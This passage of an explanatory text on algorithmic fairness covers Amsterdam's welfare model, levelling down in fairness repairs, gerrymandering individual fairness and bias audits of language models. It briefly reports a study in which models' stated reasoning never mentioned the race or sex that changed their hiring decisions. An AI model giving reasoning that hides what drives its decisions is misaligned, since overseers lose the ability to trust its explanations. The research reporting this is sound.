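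The city then reweighted the training data. Among the cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other cases. The gap between the two groups almost vanished, but the city had corrected only for nationality. The original model had already wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, and Lighthouse Reports found that they were at a greater disadvantage after the reweighting. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong (the last row of the table) also grew.

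Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes two objections to the city's project. In 2022, a council that represented benefit recipients called for an end to it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model biased against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postal codes. The figures the city later shared with journalists covered eight single characteristics and no combinations, so they can't show whether de Zwart was right.

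In 2023 the city ran the repaired model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, an employee checked each flag before anyone began a full investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications with real problems. Its bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

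The model had learned from data in which most cases were worth investigating, so its threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants. That would explain the extra flags, and the city could have raised the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal harder to explain. The weights may have suited the people in the old investigations but not the new applicants. Chance may also have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of everyone, a 22% difference would mean that it wrongly flagged about 132 women and 108 men. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

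The project's manager wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a model with such bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultants Deloitte. The model's register entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the pre-pilot finding that it treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

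Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

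## Checking what a repair does to individual people

Amsterdam judged its repair by a single gap between two groups. That gap can close in several ways, some of which harm people the repair was meant to help.

### Three repairs with the same selection rates

The lender in the first example approves 300 of 500 applicants in group A and 200 of 500 in group B. It can equalise the selection rates by approving 250 people in each group, by approving 100 more in B, or by refusing 100 more in A. Each repair changes 100 decisions. The table uses the four bands of repayment chances given earlier and assumes that the lender first changes the decisions for people closest to its threshold.

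| Repair | Newly refused in A who would have repaid | Newly approved in B who repay | Newly approved in B who default | Selection rate in both groups | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 50 people each way | 35 of 50 | 15 | 35 | 50% | 240 |
| Approve 100 more in B | None | 20 | 80 | 60% | 260 |
| Refuse 100 more in A | 70 of 100 | None | None | 40% | 240 |

The impact ratio is 1.00 in every row. The first and last repairs are also equally accurate, so a developer who compared them only on fairness and accuracy would find no difference. But one gives loans to 50 more people in B, while the other benefits nobody in B.

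Refusing 100 more people in A is levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. If a bad loan costs more than a good one earns, this is the cheapest of the three repairs, which gives the lender a reason to choose it.

Philosophers have long used levelling down as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) applies this objection to machine learning and argues that many current fairness measures lead to levelling down. Taking approvals away is sometimes right, for instance if the lender had been holding A to a lower standard than B. But in the example everyone faced the same threshold, so the 100 people in A lose their loans only to make the numbers match.

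### How often repairs level down

Earlier studies found levelling down in models for images and text. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for it in data about people's incomes, credit, health care and court records. They applied eight repairs to 32 prediction tasks, for a total of 256 combinations. The disadvantaged group's selection rate rose in 64% of the combinations and fell in 3%. The advantaged group's rate fell in 52% and rose in 7%. They conclude that these repairs usually shift benefits from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged one.

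That average combines methods with very different effects. Reweighting lowered the advantaged group's selection rate by an average of 4.3 percentage points and raised the other group's by 3.6. Adversarial debiasing lowered the advantaged group's rate by 2.6 points and raised the other group's by only 0.6, so most of its effect came from approving fewer people in the advantaged group.

*When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) reports a clearer case. The models predicted whether a person had a high income, the favourable result. The three repairs below each brought the impact ratio above 0.9.

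| | Accuracy | Men given the favourable result | Women given the favourable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 84.5% | 27.9% | 8.8% |
| Rewriting the features before training | 81.7% | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 83.2% | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| Reversing uncertain decisions | 82.3% | 9.3% | 8.8% |

The first repair doubled the women's rate, while the last left it unchanged and cut the men's rate by two-thirds. The last repair also left the disadvantaged group's rate unchanged in three of the other four datasets. Chen and Li's team did not test that repair, so the two studies do not conflict. Because repairs can differ this much, a developer has to check the particular one being used.

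Levelling down also happens in deployed systems. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta adjusts the bids it makes for housing advertisers so that the mix of people shown an ad is closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with this system switched on for one ad in each pair. In all 18 pairs compared by race, the system reduced the mismatch from more than 10% to less than 10%. But with the system on, the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12% more per person reached.

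One of the ads was for a hair product, which Meta would otherwise have shown disproportionately to Black users. In four of this ad's six pairs, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups compared. Chance may explain some of these results, because there were only six pairs and the two ads in each pair went to different random audiences. The fall in reach across all 36 pairs is stronger evidence.

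The settlement's measure does not prevent this, because it counts how often Meta shows an ad rather than how many people see it. Imana and colleagues point out that showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. They also tried balancing the audience by splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

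A developer can rule out levelling down in advance. *OxonFair* (2024) describes software that lets a developer set a minimum rate for every group, such as approving at least 70% of those who would repay. The software may still lower the rate of a group that is above the minimum if doing so improves accuracy, so it has a separate option to forbid such reductions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, based on what the group would have without any fairness requirement.

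If the lender may not lower A's selection rate, the only repair left in the table is to approve 100 more people in B, 80 of whom would default. A lender that can fund only 500 loans could not do that. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) argues more generally that limited resources restrict which fairness choices are possible. Protecting the better-off group from any loss works best where the organisation can expand what it offers and the extra approvals help the people who get them, as in medical screening.

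### When a repair relies on hair length

Many repairs use sex or race during training but not when the model makes decisions. Developers often prefer this approach because the law limits treating people differently by group. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows that this approach can lead a model to judge people by irrelevant facts.

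Researchers invented data on 2,000 job applicants, in which past hiring had depended only on experience. Men had about 11 years of experience on average and women about 5, so employers had hired far more men. Women also generally had longer hair. The researchers trained a model to equalise hiring rates between men and women without using an applicant's sex when making decisions. The model made the rates nearly equal by giving weight to hair length. It rejected several women with at least 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and accepted some less experienced men because theirs was long.

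Suppose, for example, that an employer used to hire everyone with at least 10 years of experience. The repaired model adds half a point for each centimetre of hair to the years of experience, and requires 15 points. A woman with 12 years of experience and 4 cm of hair now has 14 points and loses the job. A man with 7 years and 20 cm has 17 points and gets it. The hiring rates for women and men may now match, but this qualified woman is worse off than before the repair.

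If a model could infer everyone's sex perfectly from the other facts in the file, it could give all women the same bonus. That would avoid the harm to short-haired women, but it would have the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each sex. Such repairs also encourage developers to collect facts that reveal sex, even if those facts are unrelated to ability.

Lipton and colleagues compare such a model with one that openly uses a different threshold for each group. They prove that if both select the same share of each group, the model with open thresholds is always at least as accurate. For a fixed number of approvals in a group, the most accurate choice is to approve the people with the highest chances of a good outcome. Suppose a lender can approve only one of two applicants from the same group, who have a 90% and a 70% chance of repaying. Approving the stronger applicant and refusing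 the weaker one gives 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 correct decisions on average, while the reverse gives 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8.

Open thresholds also keep each group's candidates in order of merit, so no woman loses her place to a weaker female candidate. The developer can add a rule that every woman accepted by the original model must keep her place, and open thresholds are still the most accurate way to meet the requirement. The proof assumes that the scores are true probabilities, but real models only estimate these, and their estimates are less reliable for groups with few examples.

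The researchers also tested the idea on about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science. Women and men had been admitted at almost the same rate, so the researchers added bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other information in an application only weakly predicted the applicant's sex. Even so, the repair that did not use sex at decision time newly rejected 43 students, including five women whose applications resembled men's.

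That repair raised the impact ratio from 0.71 to 0.78 but could not raise it further. Open thresholds reached about the same ratio at the same accuracy, and could bring it close to 1.00 by giving up less than one more percentage point of accuracy. Their accuracy advantage was therefore small at the lower ratio. Their main benefits were that the developer could close the gap and knew exactly why each decision had changed.

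Open thresholds are the most transparent repair, but they are also the one that US law most clearly forbids for hiring tests. A developer who cannot use them should check the repaired model for effects like that of hair length by looking for pairs of people in the same group whose order has reversed.

### Different repairs change different people

A repair can also seem arbitrary because an equally good one would have changed decisions for different people. Krco and colleagues applied several repairs to the same model on each of five datasets. Of the people whose decisions changed under at least one repair, fewer than 9% had their decisions changed by every repair. This was true on all five datasets, whether the repairs aimed at demographic parity or at equalized odds.

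This measure can make the disagreement look larger than it is. In the data on credit card customers, one repair changed 0.4% of decisions and another changed 18%, so the overlap could not have been much above 2% even if the larger repair changed every decision that the smaller one did. But on the income data, the smallest repair changed nearly half as many decisions as the largest, so the low overlap there does reflect real disagreement about whom to change. The repairs also sometimes differed in accuracy, which ranged from 77% to 83% on the income data.

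Some methods disagreed even with themselves. The researchers trained each repair ten times on the income data.

| Repair | Average share of decisions changed | Share changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| Reversing uncertain decisions | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Rewriting the features | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| Constrained training | 18.9% | 0.1% |

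With constrained training, almost nobody's decision changed in every run. A woman could gain from one run but not the next, even though her file and the developer's settings were the same. The first two methods were stable because they follow fixed rules for adjusting a finished model's decisions.

Krco and colleagues cite a proof by Long and colleagues that fairness constraints make this kind of disagreement between models worse. They propose five questions for describing what a repair has done:

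1. How many people's decisions changed? On the reoffending data, the answer ranged from 14% to 31%.
2. Did the decisions change for the better or for the worse in each group? On the income data, more than a third of the changes made by constrained training worked against its aim, by accepting men or rejecting women.
3. What happened to the overall acceptance rate? The lender's three repairs would give 50%, 60% and 40%.
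4. Who are the people affected? Two repairs of the income model both changed decisions about women, but the women differed in education and marital status.
5. Which subgroups still fare unequally? Although the repaired income models had overall impact ratios above 0.9, almost all of them had ratios below 0.5 among people under about 26.

The last result is an example of fairness gerrymandering by age. The developer equalised outcomes between men and women overall, but young women were still much less likely than young men to get the favourable outcome.

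Some decisions are arbitrary even before a repair, however, because equally accurate models often disagree about them. In the earlier example of variance, eight models in ten would approve certain applicants from B, and two would refuse them. Most repairs also changed the decisions the original model was least certain about, where a small difference in the training data could have changed the result anyway. And someone the repaired model refuses is not entitled to a loan merely because a biased model would have given them one.

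This is a good answer to someone who would keep the original model to avoid arbitrariness. It is a weaker defence of choosing a repair without checking the alternatives, because the developer can compare several repairs before using one and choose a stable one whose changes can be explained.

### A formula for treating similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a direct test of how a system treats individuals. It turns individual fairness into a formula:

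D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

Here d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand, from 0 if they are alike in every relevant way to 1 if they could hardly be less alike. M(x) gives the probability of each possible outcome for person x, and D is the difference between two people's probabilities. For a loan, D can be the difference between their chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

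An ordinary threshold fails this test. Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference between their chances of repaying, and the lender's threshold is 50%. An applicant with a 51% chance gets a loan and one with a 49% chance is refused, although they are only 0.02 apart. A lottery in which each applicant's chance of approval equals their chance of repaying would pass. Dwork's team show that a computer can efficiently find the rule that costs the lender least among all those that pass. But a lottery is still partly arbitrary, since two identical applicants can get different answers.

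The formula also leaves the groups with unequal approval rates. The lottery would approve 60% of A and 40% of B on average, an impact ratio of 0.67, because those are the groups' average chances of repaying. Dwork and colleagues prove that their condition guarantees nearly equal selection rates only when the two groups contain a similar mix of people, as measured by the distance.

Checking how a repair treats individuals can catch abuses that equal selection rates would hide. Suppose the lender has to approve 50 more people in group B and deliberately picks people with a 10% chance of repaying over people with a 30% chance. About 5 will repay instead of 15, and the lender can later use the defaults as an excuse to refuse people from B. The selection rates are the same either way, but comparing individuals shows that the lender approved people with a 10% chance and refused people with a 30%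 chance. Their probabilities of approval differ by 1, although their chances of repaying differ by only 0.2.

### Who decides how similar two people are?

How well the formula works depends on how well the distance is chosen. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the distance or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. They say that justifying the choice of distance is one of the most challenging aspects of their approach.

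Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues that nobody has a principled way to set the distance that individual fairness uses to judge how similar two people are. One option is to let a learning algorithm find the facts that best predict the outcome and treat people as similar if they share those facts. But then someone has to check whether that algorithm is fair, and using individual fairness to check it would require another distance. Several equally accurate algorithms may also produce very different distances, which brings back the arbitrariness that the measure was supposed to prevent.

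Another option is to ask people to judge who is similar, but they may have the same prejudices that made the original decisions unfair. Applicants could each choose how the lender measures their similarity to others, but an optimistic applicant could choose a measure that conceals discrimination. Deciding which facts may count, such as zip codes, also requires a moral judgement that no formula can replace.

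These objections rule out finding a correct distance for every pair of people, but an auditor often doesn't need one for every pair. If the lender, its critics and its regulator agree that certain applicants are alike, such as two with identical finances and different surnames, the auditor can test those pairs and leave the harder comparisons unresolved.

### How to gerrymander individual fairness

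The distance is not the only weakness. Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proves that someone can start with fair scores and change them to harm a group while still satisfying the formula. The method works like folding a strip of paper. Pick two scores, a and b, with a lower than b:

- Leave every score below a unchanged.
- Reverse the scores from a to b, replacing each score x with 2a − x.
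- Lower every score above b by 2(b − a).

Folding the scores is like folding a strip of paper, which never moves two points on it further apart. If two people's scores were close enough before the fold, they still are after it. The table shows the result for job applicants when a is 60 and b is 70.

| Original score | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folded score | 55 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 60 | 70 |

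Before the fold, an employer that interviews everyone with at least 58 points would have interviewed all but the first of these applicants. After the fold, it rejects those who had 65 and 70 but still interviews the one who had 60. If most members of an ethnic group score between 60 and 70, the employer now interviews the group's weaker candidates and rejects its stronger ones. The fold also harms people outside the group who score in or just above that range, so it is most useful to an employer when the targeted group is concentrated in that range.

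Requiring the new scores to keep people in their original order would prevent this fold. A group measure can prevent other tricks, such as lowering every score by the same amount so that a group clustered just above the threshold falls below it.

A gerrymanderer can also choose the data and how to measure the distance between people. Suppose every file contains a fingerprint, so that no two people are identical, and the distance between any two people is set to 1. Räz shows that every possible model then passes, including one that rejects people by race, because the treatment of two people can never differ by more than 1. If the distance between all people is instead set to zero, the organisation has to treat everyone the same, however different their needs or qualifications.

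### Can group measures do the same work?

Because of the problems with distance, Eva prefers a group measure called base rate tracking, which avoids having to decide how similar two individuals are. It requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. The lender passes, since both gaps are 20 percentage points.

Both measures rest on the idea that differences in treatment need to match relevant differences between the people treated, but one does not strictly reduce to the other. If the lender swaps the scores of a strong and a weak applicant in B, the group's average stays the same. Eva replies, correctly, that error rates or calibration would reveal the problem if the lender made many such swaps. But a single swap that denies a reliable borrower a loan gives that borrower a reasonable complaint, even though it lowers B's true positive rate by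 only half a percentage point, which an auditor would probably attribute to chance.

Binns argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) that the two kinds of fairness do not conflict in principle, and only appear to because the measures are applied bluntly. He also considers individual fairness a kind of group fairness, because it puts everyone with the same recorded facts in the same category. Räz replies that sufficiently detailed records distinguish every person from every other. That would make the measure individual, but every model could then pass it, so it would be useless as a test.

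Group measures also reveal harms that comparisons of individuals miss. In the earlier health care example, two patients were equally ill, but one had lower costs because she could not easily get to a clinic. If the distance between patients depends on recorded costs, the two count as different, and giving more help to the patient with higher costs looks justified. Researchers found the bias only by comparing Black and White patients.

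Checking only a list of groups has the opposite weakness. Fazelpour and Lipton give the example of an employer whose appraisals depend on height or weight, although neither affects the work. A check by race and sex could find nothing wrong with these appraisals. An inspector therefore needs to make both kinds of comparison and look at the reasons for individual decisions as well as the statistics.

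### Listing the changes, finding reasons and offering appeals

A developer can make these checks before switching to a repaired model:

1. Run the original and repaired models on the same recent cases, which should not include any used for training. List every person whose decision changed, with both scores, the direction of the change and the person's protected attributes.
2. Count the gains and losses in each group and combination of groups. If the worse-off group gained nothing, look for another repair, unless the cancelled approvals were themselves mistakes.
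3. Repeat the training about ten times. If the list of people changes a great deal, choose a more stable method.
4. Look for what the affected people have in common. A simple model trained to predict whose decision changed may reveal a fact like hair length. Then look within each group for people who lost a place to someone with a lower original score.
5. Write down the reason for each kind of change in words that the organisation could give to the person concerned. "We raised the threshold, and your score is now below it" is a reason that someone can dispute. If the only explanation is that this training run happened to produce this result, the developer should not use the repair to refuse people.
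6. Offer an appeal to anyone the new model refuses, starting with those whose results varied between training runs. The reviewer needs the authority to reverse the decision and should ask for information that the file lacks, since rereading the same file will rarely show which borrowers would repay.

Appeals also change the group figures. If the lender moved 50 people each way and all 50 refused in A won their appeals, it would approve 60% of A and 50% of B, and the impact ratio would fall from 1.00 to 0.83. The lender should recalculate its fairness measures after appeals and check whether people in B who ask for a review are as likely to win as people in A.

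## Testing and correcting language models

The measures used so far do not fit language models. A language model produces text rather than approvals, so an auditor first has to decide what to count. The same model may draft a reference in one conversation and screen a job applicant in the next, so no single selection rate describes it. Most conversations also include no record of the user's race or sex. Auditors therefore usually write their own test cases and choose the race and sex of the people in them.

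### Changing only the name

In a paired test, the auditor gives the model two copies of a text that differ only in a name, a pronoun or a dialect. Economists test employers in much the same way, with invented job applications. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted that method for 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model answered "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer a phone interview.

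Only the pairs with different answers reveal a preference. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, accepted only the White name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. The gap in interview rates is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. If race made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs should divide about evenly. McNemar's test checks this by calculating

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186.

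Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only one time in 20.

Many decisions can change with the name even when the overall gap is small. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. It favoured Black names by 3.0 points overall, so it favoured the Black name in about 2,180 of those pairs and the White name in about 1,460. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, since swapping one White name for another could also change a borderline decision. An auditor can test for this by adding pairs in which both names come from the same group.

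Text outputs must be measured before they can be compared. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (Mao, Glenn and colleagues, 2026) used 30 pairs of requests for letters about invented surgeons in training. The requests in each pair differed only in the applicant's name and pronouns. Software then compared the letters on four summary measures and 28 categories of words. Because this makes 32 comparisons, the corrections for multiple tests described earlier also apply.

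Passing a paired test does not show that a model treats real applicants fairly. Suppose a model rejects everyone with a two-year gap in employment. It passes because it gives identical answers to a man and a woman with the same résumé, but it will reject more women if more women than men have taken time off to raise children. In legal terms, the test can detect disparate treatment but not disparate impact. Real applicants also reveal their sex in how they write. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites research in which women who used less feminine language in cover letters were less likely to be hired for male-dominated jobs. A test that changes only the name cannot detect this penalty.

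### Why résumé tests disagree

The early tests mostly found bias against Black men. Wilson and Caliskan studied embedding models in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). These models turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), the researchers reported that some systems discriminated significantly by race and sex, especially against Black men.

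In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. They assigned names, work histories and skills at random, so average quality was the same in every group.

| | Average score compared with White men |
|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 |
| White women | +0.22 |
| Black men | −0.30 |

An auditor who compared candidates only by race would have found Black candidates just 0.07 points behind, because the higher scores of Black women offset the lower scores of Black men. If the effects of race and sex had simply added together, Black women would have scored 0.22 − 0.30 = −0.08, but they scored highest of all.

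These differences are small. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of candidates would get a job. Black men's chances would be 1.4 percentage points below those of White men, and Black women's would be 1.7 points above. With groups of equal size, the lowest impact ratio would be about 0.91. In 2025, An and colleagues published a version of the study in *PNAS Nexus* that also covers newer models such as GPT-4o. According to *AI in hiring*, the researchers' summary for VoxDev, leading models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men.

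Other tests of newer models find the opposite for race. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. Gao and colleagues tested models dating from May 2023 to April 2026 and found that only the oldest favoured White candidates. The table shows six of the models they tested. A positive figure means the model favoured White or male names.

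| | White minus Black, percentage points | Male minus female, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | No clear gap |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

The age of the model therefore partly explains why studies disagree, but it cannot be the only reason. GPT-3.5 favoured women when An's team asked for a score and men when Gao's team asked for a yes or a no. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two other résumé studies of a single version of ChatGPT. One found extensive bias by race and sex, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

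The choice of comparison also matters. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to an identical résumé without one. One Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower whenever the résumé had a name, whether the name was Black, Hispanic or White. One Claude model scored two better résumés higher when they had names. A test that compared only Black and White names could have missed both effects.

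*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows that adding realistic details to a hiring prompt can increase a model's bias. The models showed little bias when given simple prompts from earlier studies with an added warning against discrimination. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B went from favouring Black candidates by 2 percentage points to favouring them by 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

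Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gap. The gap returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, although they had to use an older Claude for that test. Every gap favoured Black and female candidates. Meta's description included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but deleting those phrases made little difference.

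Reading a model's reasoning did not reveal its bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet was 10 to 11 percentage points more likely to interview Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which the model's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and its reasoning never mentioned either. An employer who checks only whether each explanation sounds reasonable would miss the bias.

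GPT-5.4-mini's result is encouraging, but the prompt in that test gave only the firm, job title, location and date, without a job description. Gao and colleagues also report race and sex separately, which could hide opposite effects for Black men and Black women. An employer should test combinations of race and sex with its own prompt, and test again whenever it changes the prompt or the model.

### Prejudice against a dialect

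Names are an obvious sign of race, and developers know that auditors test them. In a study published in *Nature* in 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested a less obvious sign, dialect. They gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English, none of which mentioned race, and asked about the speaker. Some of the texts were pairs with the same meaning, as "he running late" and "he is running late" would be.

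The models linked African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they were more likely to convict its speakers and to sentence them to death. When the researchers asked directly about Black people, the newer models gave much more favourable answers. Training on human feedback had reduced the models' overt prejudice but not their prejudice against the dialect.

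The newest model in that study was GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Models' preferences about names changed direction between 2023 and 2024, so the dialect results may no longer hold and need to be repeated on current models. Karvonen and Marks tested another indirect sign of race. They removed the names and added membership of an alumni group, either from a historically Black college such as Howard or from a mostly White one such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, the opposite of the dialect results. Fixing a model's response to one sign of race may therefore not fix its response to others.

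### Combinations of attributes

Two studies from 2026 look at combined attributes outside hiring. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) uses BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In one example, security staff at a shop question a Latino taxi driver and a White dentist, and the model must say who was not involved in theft. In the ambiguous version, the right answer is that nobody can tell. The other version adds that police found stolen goods in the dentist's bag.

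In the ambiguous version, where the text did not contain the answer, five of the six models usually declined to guess, which was the correct response. They were right 82% to 91% of the time on questions about race and social class, and at least 99% of the time on questions about race and sex. Llama 3, the weakest model, was right 46% and 24% of the time, respectively. When the text did contain the answer, stereotypes still affected accuracy. On race and class, GPT-4o was right 79% of the time if the answer fitted a stereotype and 67% if it contradicted one.

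Boufaied and colleagues report the opposite pattern for race and sex in five models. That finding is doubtful because each model's reported accuracy on questions that contradict a stereotype is identical to its bias score, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other.

They also measured how evenly favourable answers were spread across subgroups. No model scored above 0.03 on the measure of Kearns and colleagues, which multiplies a subgroup's gap by its size. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.11 for race and class on differential fairness, which compares subgroups directly. Since e^1.11 is about 3, one subgroup could receive the favourable answer about three times as often as another.

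The size factor probably explains the difference, because it allows large gaps in small subgroups. But neither measure accounts for which answer was right, so some of the unevenness may come from the questions rather than the models.

Asking each question only once can also miss a problem. The researchers asked each model 448 of the questions 20 times each. Among 112 ambiguous questions about wrongdoing, Llama 3 gave a stereotyped answer at least once to all of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash to 12, GPT-4o to five and Claude Sonnet 4 to none.

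In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what happened when they added a second attribute to existing questions about one attribute, without changing the facts or the right answer. For example, "a man and a woman" became "an Asian man and an Asian woman". They tested ten models on their benchmark, ComFair, which contains 479,066 such questions.

In one task, models had to recognise whether a text was biased. When the researchers added "Black" to texts about sex, GPT-5-mini changed 17% of its right answers to wrong ones and 52% of its wrong answers to right ones. Its score rose from 0.65 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 0.47 to 0.64 with "Black" but fell to 0.35 with "White".

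Any extra word might change some answers, so for a related task the researchers also inserted "standing". Across five models, the average score rose by 0.10 with "Black" and 0.02 with "White", and fell by 0.01 with "standing". So the effect seems to come mostly from race, although the scores of two of the five models hardly changed with any of the words.

The models also wrote continuations of short texts, and another model, GPT-5.2, rated the continuations for bias on a scale of 0 to 100. Adding "White" to texts about sex raised the bias rating for all ten models, by 1 to 11 points. Adding "Black" raised it for six and lowered it for four. This may be because developers have trained models to be more careful when a text mentions a Black person. People who rated a sample of the continuations agreed with GPT-5.2 about the direction of the change in 35 of 40 comparisons.

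Adding attributes often changed which models ranked as fairest, but a high rank can mislead. Qwen3-8B had the highest score for recognising bias in the original texts about sex, and none of its answers changed when the researchers added a race. However, the answers of a model that called every text biased would not change either.

### When equal treatment gives the wrong answer

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. An image generator trained on skewed pictures may show a White man whenever someone asks for a doctor, so Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. That is reasonable when the user asks for a doctor without specifying race, but it makes a picture of German soldiers in 1943 inaccurate. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and admitted that its tuning had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

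Text models make similar mistakes. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) report in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that Claude said military fitness requirements were the same for men and women, and that Gemini recommended the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of China's last emperor.

Ordinary fairness tests rarely catch this. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 of them and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 by ignoring all differences between groups. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions in which the right answer treats two groups differently half the time and alike the other half. One question is which headgear a shop with a no-hats rule may forbid a job applicant to wear. The answer is a baseball cap but not a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religion.

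They use two measures:

- Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for different treatment that the model gets right.
- Contextual awareness is A/(A + W), where A is the number of those right answers and W is the number of times the model treats groups differently when it should treat them alike.

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions of the first kind right, and wrongly separates the groups in 200 of the second kind. Its difference awareness is 60% and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 75%. Guessing gives about 33% on both.

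GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 95% on two popular fairness tests but rarely above 75% on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness, so weak difference awareness may persist as models improve.

Half of the benchmark tests facts, such as law and the religious make-up of countries, and the rest depends on values. One set of questions is about whether extra effort should go into recruiting Black or White people for an occupation, and "Black" counts as correct where Black people are under-represented. Someone who opposes such efforts would reject that answer, so a low score on this set may reflect political disagreement. Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the parts of the benchmark that match their own values. The benchmark leaves out medicine, but they cite research in which medical models that ignored race were worse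 at correcting racial disparities.

### Correcting a model with instructions

The easiest correction is to tell the model to be fair. Karvonen and Marks found that in hiring, this worked with simple prompts but failed with realistic ones. They tried four instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed explanation of fair hiring, and some combinations of model, prompt and instruction still had gaps of up to 15 points.

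Instructions to avoid bias can also make a model deny real differences. Wang and colleagues found that such instructions lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. For example, a model correctly said that women were over-represented in an occupation, but after such an instruction it said that neither sex was.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the value-based half of the benchmark on ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna. They also tried a two-step method in which the model first decides whether group membership matters and then answers. The table gives GPT-5.6-Luna's results on recruiting for occupations.

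| | Right when one group should get extra help | Right when neither should | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 77% | 44% | 60% |
| "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes" | 5% | 100% | 52% |
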